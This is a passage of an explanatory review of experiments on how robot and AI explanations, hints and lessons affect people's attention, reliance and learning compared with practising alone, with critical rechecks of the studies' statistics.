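People may also reject a good suggestion because they notice that the reason is bad. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected pictures of chocolate for faults with an AI that could highlight where it had found one. Sometimes the AI was right that there was a fault but highlighted the wrong place. Some people seem to have looked there, found nothing and decided that the chocolate was fine. The researchers warn that misplaced highlights can be worse than no highlights, particularly when the AI is usually right.

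A wrong reason that nobody notices is probably the greater danger for learning, because a learner who believes it can keep applying it after the AI is gone, while a wrong suggestion affects only one answer. In the experiment in *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of written explanations. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, wrong explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and when they worked alone afterwards.

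Baer and colleagues caution that such experiments compare right explanations with plainly wrong ones, and that the effects could come from changes in trust or reliance rather than in understanding. In their own experiment, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of a quantity changing over time. A highlight marked the part of the chart that the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the AI had actually used. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then took a test on 20 charts without feedback.

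Predictions were less accurate when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so people may be able to tolerate slightly wrong explanations. People's ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted only in the group with fully correct highlights. This suggests that people in the other groups had trouble noticing that the highlights were misleading them.

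Wrong reasons can't explain why the assisted learners at the plant did worse on the test, since the reasons they heard were always true.

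## What do explanations do to attention?

The plant experiment doesn't answer this question, because Matarese and colleagues did not record where learners looked or give them a second task to measure how much attention the first one left over. They inferred what learners attended to from how quickly learners decided and how often they switched to the advice. For instance, they suggest that extra mental load (the demand a task places on limited working memory) may have led learners to use rules of thumb about when to follow the advice. But learners who switched quickly could also have understood the reason for the advice at once.

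An explanation can direct a learner's attention to the gauge that matters. It can also use up attention, because she has to listen to it, understand it and perhaps check it. Other researchers have measured these effects more directly, though mostly in people supervising a robot or following its instructions.

### Playing a game while watching a robot

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured attention with a second task. Sixty adults played the video game Snake on a laptop while Cozmo, a small robot on treads, drove across a map with 36 squares. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as one with a comet on it. Each person watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot entered one of these squares early in one run, late in another and never in the third.

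The experimenter told half of the participants only to press the button if the robot hit the comets. She told the other half that the robot's programming was meant to avoid the comets, and that they should press the button if it hit them anyway. This was the only explanation they got, and it didn't describe the robot's route or give a reason for any particular turn.

In Snake, players use the arrow keys to steer a moving snake towards food, and the snake dies if it hits a wall or itself. Players couldn't pause the game, so they had to take their eyes off the moving snake to look at the robot. Fewer key presses, longer gaps between presses and more deaths therefore suggest that a player was attending to the robot. Rosenthal and Carter also treat attention to the game as a measure of trust and reliance, because a person who expects the robot to do its job doesn't need to watch it.

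The inference from attention to reliance is weaker. Someone might keep playing because she relies on the robot, or because she likes Snake and doesn't care about comets. Key presses are also an imperfect measure of attention. Players left longer gaps between presses around the time of an error than when there was none (p = 0.029), which Rosenthal and Carter interpret as closer monitoring. But players also had to press the report button at that point, which could have interrupted the game even if they had barely been watching.

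The explanation had no overall effect on any of the three game measures, but its effect on key presses (F = 3.161, p = 0.045) and deaths (F = 4.374, p = 0.014) varied between maps. On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and died less often, but on the third map the two groups were about the same. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps people only while a robot is new to them.

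This evidence is thin. The groups did not differ significantly on any single map, although one chart is captioned as showing a significant difference in key presses. If the researchers had corrected for using three game measures, only the result for deaths would have remained significant. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the effect may have faded because of something about the third map rather than because people had got used to the robot.

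Rosenthal and Carter also argue that the game detected changes in trust that questionnaires missed. This may be true of the explanation, which had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the robot, but it is not true of the robot's errors. The paper's introduction says that errors made no difference to the questionnaire answers, but according to its results section, people said they trusted the robot less after an error (p < 0.0001). The questionnaires showed the effect of errors much more clearly than the game did.

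### When is it sensible to look away?

Someone who supervises a robot while doing another job shouldn't watch it all the time. Suppose a player loses half a point each time she glances at the robot and 20 points each time she misses an error. A glance is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.5% chance of catching an error she would otherwise miss, since 0.5/20 = 0.025. So she should mostly play if the robot goes wrong on one square in a hundred, but check every square if it goes wrong on one in ten. Looking away becomes over-reliance when errors are so likely, or lose her so many points, that she should have checked.

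By this standard, people who heard the explanation don't seem to have over-relied on the robot. Both groups reported errors quickly and accurately, and the explanation made no significant difference to how long they took. On the first two maps, people with the explanation may have played better without supervising any worse. But supervising the robot was so easy that the experiment could hardly have detected any harm. Rosenthal and Carter suggest that the result might change with a harder game or a robot that made more mistakes.

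The explanation could well have misled people in a more demanding task. Both groups knew which squares to watch, so the explanation added only the suggestion that errors would be rare. This was wrong, because the researchers had set the robot to enter one of these squares in two runs out of three. Someone who believed the explanation would have had good reason to look away, and would have been more likely to miss what the robot did next.

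Recording people's gaze would not be enough to tell whether they were looking where they should. *Attune* (2026) describes a study that tracked people's eyes while they monitored robots. Their eyes reliably moved to the other robot when it was doing precise work, but individuals differed a good deal in how they divided their attention. The researchers had no independent standard for where people ought to look, so they don't judge whether participants looked where the task required or at whatever caught their eye. Participants were also talking as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

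Explanations can also make each glance more useful. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) built a robot head whose screen eyes show a reflection of whatever the robot is attending to. They asked 33 people to give the robot pick-and-place jobs and interrupt it if it did something wrong. People noticed wrong actions earlier with the reflections than with plain eyes, even though nobody had told them what the eyes were for. Unlike the sentence about comets, the reflections kept changing as the robot worked, so a person could see that it was attending to the wrong object, perhaps before it picked the object up.

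Learners at the plant didn't need to supervise iCub, because it couldn't touch the panel, so they lost nothing by looking away from the robot. But if they looked away from the gauges, they might miss the effects of their own actions. An eye tracker could show whether people with the robot watched the gauges less in the few seconds after they confirmed an action. If they did, that would help explain their lower scores on the scenario questions.

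### Hints after a mistake

In *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task*, Ackermann, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied people learning from a robot rather than supervising it. A humanoid robot gave 90 adults instructions in Swahili, which none of them knew, about where to put everyday objects such as a bottle or a book. There were 12 objects and 16 possible places, and people had up to 30 minutes. After each placement, the robot said in German whether it was right. If it was wrong, the robot also said in Swahili where the object now was, so every mistake gave the learner some evidence about what the words meant.

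After some mistakes, the robot added a hint that didn't give away the answer. For a task hint, it might ask the learner how she could break the sentence into smaller parts. For a reflection hint, it might ask what had made her choose that position.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of three schemes. In the first, the robot was supposed to give a hint after every mistake. In the second, the chance of a hint rose if the learner had been doing badly or enjoying the task less. The third set the chance the same way but fitted the hints to the learner's own mistakes. For example, the robot might add that the last word of the sentence could have helped the learner.

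Learners did better after hints. The reported correlations imply that, after a mistake, they got the next placement right about 22% of the time with no hint, 30% with a task hint and 36% with a reflection hint. Ackermann and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between five-minute blocks, and estimated an effect of 0.13 for task hints (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23) and 0.18 for reflection hints (0.08 to 0.28). These effects make sense as changes in probability, so 0.13 would mean an increase of 13 percentage points.

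The model uses the second scheme as its reference point and adds adjustments to that scheme's effect to get the effects in the other two. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of a correct placement after a hint, compared with no hint, and each group's actual success rate after all its mistakes.

| Scheme | Task hint | Reflection hint | Next placement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint after every mistake, general wording | +14 points | +17 points | 27% |
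| Adjusted number of hints, general wording | +13 points | +18 points | 27% |
| Adjusted number of hints, personalised wording | −3 points | +11 points | 31% |

Personalising task hints reduced their effect by 0.16 (0.04 to 0.29, p = 0.012). That is slightly more than the benefit of a general task hint, so personalised task hints do not seem to have improved the next attempt. The drop for reflection hints was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

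Personalised feedback was nevertheless associated with better overall performance, by 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15, p = 0.024). Science of Intelligence's *Can a robot tutor give too much help?* calls it the most effective strategy for overall performance, which is too strong. The model estimates the effect of hints separately, so the 0.08 probably applies to attempts that followed a mistake without a hint. Across all mistakes, the personalised group was only four points ahead of the others, and the simple correlation between being in that group and performance was not significant (r = 0.10, p = 0.364).

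The two results may also be less independent than they look, because the same chance variation could produce both. Suppose people in the personalised group happened to do unusually well after mistakes with no hint. Their overall estimate would go up, and their hints would look less useful because the model compares attempts after a hint with attempts after none.

The first scheme also has an unexplained problem. People in that group should have heard a hint after every mistake, but the published averages show hints after only about 70% of mistakes. If the robot left out hints for reasons related to how the learner was doing, comparing attempts with and without hints could be misleading.

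### Was mental load the cause?

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that personalised hints overloaded people. These hints were longer and more specific, so a learner who had just made a mistake had more to take in before she tried again. That effort might help her later, because she would have processed the information more deeply. This is plausible, but they did not measure mental load, and they describe the idea as an assumption.

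A simpler possibility is that people couldn't use some personalised hints immediately. After a mistake, learners could choose any remaining object next. If the robot reminds a learner that she has already tried the bottle in that position, and she then picks up the book, the reminder may not help her with the book. It could still save her a mistake when she comes back to the bottle. Such a hint would have no immediate effect but some overall benefit, even if it didn't overload anyone.

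A second task could help decide between these explanations. The learner might press a foot pedal whenever she hears a tone, and slower presses just after a personalised hint would suggest that the hint was taking up more of her attention. At the plant, an experimenter could use the same test to compare the speed of presses after a suggestion alone and after a suggestion with a reason. The pedal task would itself take some attention, so the experimenter would also need learners without it to see how much it affects learning.

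Ackermann and colleagues base their account on Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works by moving a learner's attention. Feedback helps when it keeps her attention on the task and can do harm when it draws it elsewhere, for example to herself. Kluger and DeNisi reviewed 131 studies and found that feedback improved performance by 0.38 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in about a third of the studies.

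One result from the Swahili task fits this theory. Task hints helped more when people started a block more bored, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point boredom scale (p = 0.039). The hints may have brought their attention back to the task. However, the confidence interval starts at zero, and most people reported hardly any boredom, so the data include few very bored learners.

The benefit of task hints was also about 5 points smaller for each question a person had answered correctly on a six-question reasoning test. By that estimate, a general task hint would add about 24 points for someone who got two questions right but only 4 points for someone who got all six. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the hints repeated what stronger learners could already do, and may have interfered with their own thinking.

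None of this shows whether people learned more with the robot than they would have without it. The original experiment had a fourth group of 30 people, whom this analysis leaves out because they received no hints. But they too worked with the robot, which told them whether each placement was right. The success rates also measure assisted performance, since the robot was there for every attempt.

### Naming the action to avoid

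An instruction can direct attention by ruling something out. Groß, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding the human partner by contrastive guidance in an explanatory human-robot dialogue*, tested this with Floka, a virtual robot head on a monitor. Thirty-one people used a touchscreen to do simple jobs, such as mixing the liquids in a bottle. Each job had two possible actions, each with its own finger gesture, and Floka told people which to use. Some instructions also named the action to avoid, as in "now shake, not sway", while others replaced the negation with a filler, as in "now shake, let's go". Everyone heard both kinds over four rounds of five jobs.

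Groß and colleagues call the instructions that contain a negation "contrastive", but these instructions are not contrastive explanations like those used at the plant, because Floka named the wrong action without giving any reason to avoid it.

People took longer to touch the screen after an instruction with a negation, by about 0.4 seconds early on. They then lifted their finger fewer times before getting the gesture right, and their movements were closer to the ones Floka had shown them. In the model, the initial difference between their movements and Floka's was about 18% lower than after an instruction with a filler. People also rated the instructions with a negation as more helpful.

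The negation didn't significantly affect whether people started with the right action (p = 0.32). Their first gesture matched the instruction in 548 of 620 jobs, with only a small difference between the two kinds of instruction. The negation did help people carry out the gesture more smoothly and accurately, which is a fairly narrow kind of understanding.

The advantage of negation also faded with practice. Groß and colleagues write that people's movements improved faster after instructions with a negation, but their estimates show the opposite. The difference between people's movements and Floka's fell by about 33 units a round after instructions with a filler, and by about 15 after instructions with a negation. By the fourth round, most of the advantage of negation and nearly all of the delay it caused had disappeared.

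The researchers attribute the delay to the extra mental work of processing a negation. Earlier studies of language have often found this effect, so they may be right. But they inferred the extra work from reaction times, and some of the delay could come from listening, because naming a second action takes longer than saying "let's go". At the plant, people who heard contrastive explanations from the computer decided faster than those who heard classical ones, so adding a contrast does not always slow people down. A half-second delay also matters little when asking the robot for advice already takes several seconds.

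### Does judging explanations get easier with skill?

A beginner has to judge a robot's explanations before she knows much about the task. *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*, Packy's (2025) doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, examined whether judging explanations takes less effort once people have learned the task. In three studies, people judged computer-generated explanations that ranged from more to less correct, both before and after learning to carry out a complex sequence of steps.

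In the first study, people worked alone and Packy recorded only their behaviour. In the other two, they worked with a humanoid robot. She asked how much they trusted it and how heavy their mental workload felt, and recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through sensors on the scalp. She looked at theta and alpha waves, which tend to change with mental effort. This comes closer to measuring load than anything in the plant or Swahili experiments, though the waves can also change for other reasons, such as tiredness.

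Packy concludes that people built an internal model of the sequence while learning it, and that this model let them judge the quality of an explanation with less mental effort. Only the dissertation's abstract is public, and it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is. People might also find the second round of judging easier just because they had done it before. Ruling this out would require a group that judged the explanations twice without learning the task in between.

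A person may show little effort because they are skilled enough to spot a bad reason at a glance, or because they have stopped checking. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by measuring both brain activity and how accurately the person judges wrong explanations.

Learners at the plant could ask for reasons from the first minute, which, if Packy is right, is when those reasons were hardest to judge. The self-taught group never had to divide its attention this way. But in the Swahili results, the people who did worse on the reasoning test gained the most from task hints, so we shouldn't assume that beginners should do without help.

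## When has a robot's help beaten practice alone?

Adults who got lessons from a small robot solved a logic puzzle in about a third less time than adults who practised alone, so the plant result isn't a general rule. Few other robot experiments make this comparison. Most give the group without a robot a different teacher, a screen or no chance to learn the material.

### Lessons on logic puzzles

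In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues gave 100 adults four puzzles called nonograms. The player shades boxes in a grid, ten by ten in this study, to match the numbers beside each row and column. A row marked "4 2" needs four shaded boxes together, then a gap, then two more. Everyone first watched a five-minute video and read two pages about the rules, then had up to 15 minutes for each puzzle.

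The players were in five groups of about 20. One group worked alone. Three groups got lessons that a program chose to suit each player. One of these groups got them from Keepon, a small yellow robot shaped like a snowman, one from a video of Keepon, and one from its voice only. The last group also got lessons from the robot, but the program picked them at random from those that applied to the current board.

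The tutor paused each puzzle three times, either when the player had made no move for 45 seconds or when she had filled 25, 50 or 75 boxes. Each lesson lasted 21 to 47 seconds and taught one of ten strategies. One is for an empty row that needs a single stretch of *n* shaded boxes, where *n* is more than 5. The stretch covers boxes 1 to *n* if it starts at the left edge, and boxes 11 − *n* to 10 if it ends at the right edge. The 2*n* − 10 boxes from 11 − *n* to *n* are therefore shaded wherever the stretch goes. For a stretch of seven, the player can shade boxes 4 to 7 straight away.

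The program kept a score for each strategy to personalise the lessons. The score rose when the player used the strategy and fell when she missed a chance to use it. The tutor taught the strategy with the lowest score among those that applied to the board.

The fourth puzzle was the first one turned by 90 degrees. Nobody seems to have noticed, so the solving times for the two puzzles are directly comparable. The table gives the average times in minutes.

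| Group | First puzzle | Fourth puzzle | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 13.6 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Robot, random lessons | 13.8 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Voice, personalised lessons | 12.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Video, personalised lessons | 12.8 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Robot, personalised lessons | 12.7 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

On the fourth puzzle, people who had personalised lessons from the robot were four minutes faster than people who worked alone. Leyzberg and colleagues report that the robot group was significantly faster than every other group (p ≤ 0.03). It was faster than the people working alone by about 1.4 standard deviations. With groups of 20, a difference that large would give a p-value below 0.001. The voice and video groups were also faster than the people working alone, by more than chance would easily explain.

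Extra time doesn't explain the advantage. Before the fourth puzzle, people working alone had spent an average of 38.9 minutes on the first three. People with the robot had spent 32.1 minutes solving them and 3 to 7 minutes listening to nine lessons, for a total of 35 to 39. The lessons saved about as much time as they took, whereas at the plant, learners' time for asking and listening came out of a fixed half hour.

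However, the lessons continued during the fourth puzzle, so the times reflect immediate help as well as earlier learning. On the first puzzle, the groups with personalised lessons were about a minute faster than the people working alone, which gives a rough idea of how much three lessons help immediately. If three lessons also saved about a minute on the fourth puzzle, the other three minutes of the robot group's lead came from earlier learning. That is only an estimate, because the groups may have differed in ability and later lessons may have been more or less useful than early ones. A fifth puzzle without lessons would have shown how much of the lead came from learning.

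### Did it matter that a robot gave the lessons?

Leyzberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's physical presence improved learning, but their numbers don't support this well. For the fourth puzzle, they report p = 0.03 for the robot against the video and p = 0.02 for the robot against the voice, but their published averages and spreads give about 0.23 and 0.14. They also report that the robot group improved by 5.8 minutes, although subtracting the group's average times gives 5.1. With the smaller figure, the robot group improved only about a minute more than the video group, which chance could explain.

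Later evidence suggests that a robot's body adds little. Ackermann, Henke and colleagues studied 56 students who used a computer tutoring system called Betty's Brain. Some saw its tutors only on the screen, while others also had physical robots beside them. The robots' presence was not significantly related to how well students did. De Winter and colleagues found that robots outperformed screens and other virtual teaching by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Judging from their statistics, this average covers 26 comparisons and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35.

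The choice of lesson mattered more. People who got random lessons from the robot finished the fourth puzzle only 1.3 minutes faster than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 from the published figures). They were 2.7 minutes slower than people who got personalised lessons from the same robot (p ≈ 0.01). Even the random lessons applied to the board in front of the player, so the personalised lessons seem to have helped by teaching people strategies they weren't already using.

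The random-lesson group's results count slightly against the idea that learners at the plant were reluctant to fail in front of an expert. Keepon often turned its head to follow the player's cursor, so these people were being watched, and their lessons were rather poorly chosen, yet they did no worse than people who were alone. However, shading the wrong box is a less conspicuous failure than damaging a reactor.

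### Lessons on division and prime numbers

Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (2015), also had a group that practised without lessons, but they compared it with a group that learned from a screen. The 45 children, aged 7 or 8, sorted 32 numbers and then 24 more on a touchscreen, according to whether each could be divided by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Eleven children just practised, while another eleven also got a short spoken lesson with two worked examples before each part of the second round. To test whether a number divides by 3, for instance, they learned to add up its digits and see whether the total divides by 3. The children with lessons improved by 14.7 percentage points from the first round to the second, compared with 5.4 for the children without (p = 0.006).

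A seven-year-old would hardly ever discover the rule about adding digits through practice alone. But this result also measures assisted performance, because the children had just heard the lesson and got a reminder halfway through each part. Both groups sorted the same number of examples, but the lessons took extra time, so the groups did not spend equal time on the task.

The children with lessons then learned to use division to identify prime numbers, as did two groups taught by the robot NAO. They sorted 12 numbers before the lessons and 12 afterwards. No group practised prime numbers alone, so this part compares only ways of teaching.

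| Teacher | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 5.9 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Robot with unsociable behaviour | 6.3 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Robot with sociable behaviour | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

The sociable robot used the child's name, returned the child's gaze and gestured at the right moments, while the unsociable robot looked away and gestured at the wrong moments. Only the children with the unsociable robot improved significantly. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a robot helps children learn but that sociable behaviour can undo the benefit.

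Neither conclusion follows, because one group's gain can be significant and another's not even when the two gains hardly differ. Kennedy and colleagues directly compared the gains of the unsociable-robot and screen groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.664). They don't report the same test for the two robot groups, but their figures give p ≈ 0.48. The study therefore doesn't show that sociable behaviour hurt learning, despite its subtitle.

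The evidence that the sociable robot attracted attention is stronger. While the worked examples were on the screen during the lesson on primes, children looked at it for 26.9 seconds a minute, compared with 17.0 for the unsociable robot (p = 0.016). This could have distracted them, but children can also listen while looking at a robot, and Kennedy and colleagues don't report whether those who looked at it more learned less. The sociable robot also gave half as many reminders and more practice on the numbers each child found hard, so the two robots differed in more than their manner.

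### When the control group couldn't learn the material

In one of the earliest robot teaching experiments, Draper and Clayton (1992) taught 75 preschool children about birds using a human teacher, a moving robot, a stationary robot or a tape recorder. The children then answered questions in 20-minute interviews. *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* (Serholt, Ekström and colleagues, 2022) reports that children taught by either robot learned significantly more than the control group, and that children taught by the human teacher learned the most.

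De Winter and colleagues cite this experiment as a comparison with no intervention. A child who gets no lesson about birds has nothing to practise and can't discover the facts by trying things out. The result shows children can learn from a robot, but not whether they learn more than they would by exploring alone.

Children looked at the instructor or the visual aids 91% of the time with the teacher, 88% with the moving robot, 78% with the stationary robot and 60% with the tape recorder. The difference in looking time between the teacher and the moving robot was not significant, yet children learned clearly more from the teacher. Holding children's gaze was therefore not enough for the robot to teach as well as the teacher did.

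Serholt and colleagues point out the same weakness in a Japanese study of children aged 3 to 5 learning English verbs. Some children taught each new word to a robot, while the others moved on to the next word. The first group learned more, but only they had practised the words.

De Winter and colleagues' averages have this problem too, because none of their six types of control group isolates people who practise the same task by themselves. The types are a human teacher, a virtual interface, an audio recording, paper materials, an unrelated task and no training. The robots' average lead over no training was 0.75, but judging by the statistics, this comes from only eight comparisons. Their average lead over an unrelated task, such as playing with the robot without using its teaching material, was 0.38.

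The published averages may also be too favourable. Across all types of control group, the average advantage was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 in studies from elsewhere, and the choice of control group did not explain the gap. De Winter and colleagues warn that successful studies may be overrepresented.

Newer robots that run language models can hold a conversation about the material, but studies of them still need a comparison group that works alone. *Teachy Mini* (2026) describes one such robot tutor, which asks guiding questions and bases its explanations on lecture slides. In a test with 24 people learning about research methods, it did not produce significantly more learning than a version without these design principles. Every participant had a robot, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than studying alone.

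### Children who taught a robot

In the best comparison with practice alone, children taught the robot. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 58 children aged 8 and 9 who were learning French at a British primary school. Their teacher gave them all a lesson. Two days later, some practised by answering questions on a tablet, while others watched a small humanoid robot answer the questions and told it whether each answer was right.

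The robot started by guessing and learned from the child's feedback. It kept an estimate, *Q*, of how good each answer was. When the child judged an answer, the robot changed its estimate to *Q* + α(*h* − *Q*), where *h* was +1 if she called the answer right and −1 if she called it wrong, and α set how fast the robot learned. With α at 0.5, an estimate that started at 0 would rise to 0.5 after one approval and 0.75 after two. The robot improved only if the child judged correctly, so she had a reason to think about each answer or look it up.

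Children who taught the robot and children who practised alone each did 15 rounds and took a test two weeks later. On names for parts of the body, those who had taught the robot scored 0.9 points higher than before the session, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The difference on French grammar was not significant, although the abstract describes the benefit as especially clear for grammar.

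The children took this test later and without help, so it measures lasting learning better than the tests in the puzzle and plant experiments. But the children who taught the robot spent more than twice as long on each question, and may have remembered more words because of the extra study time. The children who taught the robot vocabulary also practised grammar alone. If they had better memories than the others, that would have exaggerated the robot's benefit for vocabulary and hidden a benefit for grammar.

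The robot also gave these children very little help. It didn't act as an expert, and its early answers were often wrong. The result therefore supports learning alongside a robot, but not learning from an expert one. None of the experiments described here shows that people who get advice from a robot do better on a later unaided test than people who practise the same task alone.

### Why might help win on one task and lose on another?

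When a tutor tells a learner something, the learner saves time but loses a chance to work it out. Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give. The right amount depends partly on how likely the learner is to find the answer alone.

Suppose a learner remembers 60% of the rules a robot tells her and 90% of the rules she discovers herself. Practicing alone, she takes 150 steps in half an hour. If each step has a one in 20 chance of revealing a particular rule, she will almost certainly discover it and has about a 90% chance of knowing it on the test, so she would do better without the robot. If the chance is one in 500, she has only a 26% chance of discovering the rule and a 23% chance of knowing it on the test, so she would do much better with the robot. The two methods work equally well when her chance of discovering the rule is about 67%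 (0.6/0.9).

These numbers are invented, but the plant is probably closer to the first case and the rule about adding digits to the second. A learner with a robot can discover things too. The robot's help harms her learning only if it replaces attempts that would have taught her more. Matarese and colleagues similarly recommend that an AI assistant invite people to explore by themselves.

Failure can also prepare a learner for later help, an idea known as productive failure. Someone who has got stuck on a problem knows which part she doesn't understand, so she can make better use of an explanation. This can't be the whole reason for the self-taught group's success at the plant, because nobody explained anything to them after they failed. But the idea suggests that people might do even better if they practised alone for 15 minutes before getting access to the robot.

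The learners with the robot had to choose an action before asking, but they could ask before seeing what the action did. In the puzzle experiment, players had usually filled part of the board or been stuck for 45 seconds before a lesson began. This timing may have made the lessons more useful, but Leyzberg and colleagues did not test a group that heard the same lessons before starting.

Constant guidance can improve performance during practice but leave people worse off when it ends, because they have learned to do the task only with the guidance. This is an example of the gap between performance and learning that Soderstrom and Bjork describe.

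An experiment with physical guidance shows why the risk is hard to measure. In *Towards Effective Robot Tutoring for Skills Acquisition* (2020), Belgiovine, Rea and colleagues asked 32 adults to keep a virtual pendulum upright using a robotic joystick. The participants made one attempt without help, five in which the system slowed the pendulum's fall, and three more without help. Their performance dropped when the help stopped but stayed better than on the first attempt.

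The drop doesn't show that the help harmed learning, since the pendulum had become harder to control. The remaining improvement doesn't show that the help was useful either, because people might have improved as much after five unaided attempts. Settling both questions would require a group without help, which the experiment didn't have. Half of the participants believed that iCub was providing the help. They found the training more interesting than the others did (p < 0.001), but improved by about the same amount.

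### What separates these tasks from the plant?

The table compares the plant with the four tasks on which children or adults with lessons or a robot beat a control group.

| Task | Who starts the help | Can the learner find the answer by trial? | What failure costs | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | The learner, at any step | Often, because the gauges respond at once. | A restart | What an action would do, without help |
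| Nonograms | The tutor, three times a puzzle | Partly, but she has to reason out the strategies. | Time, because later moves build on the mistake | To solve a puzzle, with lessons continuing |
| Division | The screen, before each part | Rarely, for the rule about adding digits. | A wrong answer | To sort numbers, soon after the lesson |
| Facts about birds | The teacher, robot or tape recorder | No. | Nothing, since there is nothing to try | To recall the lesson, without help |
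| French vocabulary | The child can ask for a hint, or the robot suggests one. | Only by guessing and seeing the correct answer. | A correction | To match words two weeks later, without help |

The most important difference is probably that trial and error works at the plant but not in a nonogram. At the plant, a learner who lowers the regulatory rods sees the temperature rise. In a nonogram, she learns very little from shading a box at random, because she may not find out it was wrong until much later. The experimenters also told players to reason and not to guess. People working alone still improved by two minutes, so they must have learned something, but they had no gauges to check after every move.

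A failure teaches more when the learner can tell what caused it. Damaging the plant ends one attempt but shows her a limit she can avoid next time. A mistake in a nonogram can spoil the whole board without showing her which inference was wrong. How much a mistake sets her back may therefore matter less than what she learns from it.

The help also suited some tests better than others. A strategy for filling in boxes is what someone needs to solve another nonogram, and a rule for dividing by 3 is what she needs to sort numbers. The test at the plant was about predicting what would happen next, so the robot's reasons for when to act were less useful there. Learners might have done better if the robot had explained how the rods affected the water and temperature.

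Who starts the help could matter because it affects how much help people get. Keepon gave 12 lessons in total and players couldn't ask for more, so they had to make nearly all of their moves without advice. A learner at the plant could ask at every step, so she could let the robot choose most of her actions. But a learner who controls the help can also ignore it when she wants to explore, so this difference doesn't necessarily favour the tutor.

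None of these experiments varied any of the four differences while also including a group that practised alone. The puzzle experiment did vary how lessons were chosen, and personalised lessons worked better than random ones. The contrastive explanations at the plant also depended on the learner, but only on the action she had just chosen. The program didn't track which rules she had yet to learn, and the explanations didn't raise test scores.

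An experimenter could test whether it matters who starts the help by adding a group to the nonogram experiment. Players in this group could press a button as often as they liked to make the robot name the next box to shade and give a reason. Another group would get Keepon's 12 lessons, and a third would play alone. Everyone would then solve a fifth puzzle without help. If the players with the button did worse than those who played alone, while the players with lessons did better, the type of help would matter more than the task. To find out whether the difference came from the button or the content of the advice, the experimenter would need a fourth group that could ask for the same strategy lessons at any time.

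## Which kinds of explanation help people learn?

The explanations with the best evidence show learners why the choice they would probably make is worse than the recommended one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people working at screens, and it conflicts with the plant experiment, where people who heard such explanations scored lower than people who worked alone.

Matarese and colleagues suspect that the learners who had help accepted advice too passively. If so, a robot could make people think before accepting advice, give a reason without a recommendation, offer hints instead of answers, or get people to explain mistakes. Researchers have tried all four approaches on screens but did not always test what people learned.

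### Thinking before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing means designing help so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

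When the AI was wrong, people picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time with plain explanations and 48% with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with plain explanations, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Across all the pictures, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. At the plant, where the advice was nearly always right, forcing would probably reduce assisted performance a little, so it would be worthwhile only if people learned more. Buçinca and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether forcing helps people learn more.

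The researchers say that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings differed less than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but there was no significant difference in trust, in how difficult they found the task or in how much they wanted to use the system. However, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the most effective designs often seem frustrating or cumbersome, but the questionnaire in the meal experiment included no question about frustration.

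Forcing may also help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

The plant experiment used two of these designs. Assisted learners had to choose an action before asking for advice, and they heard advice only when they asked. They still did worse on the test than the self-taught group, so these two designs were not enough to make learning with the robot or computer better than practicing alone. The designs may still have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that got advice without choosing first.

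### Explaining why the learner's choice is worse

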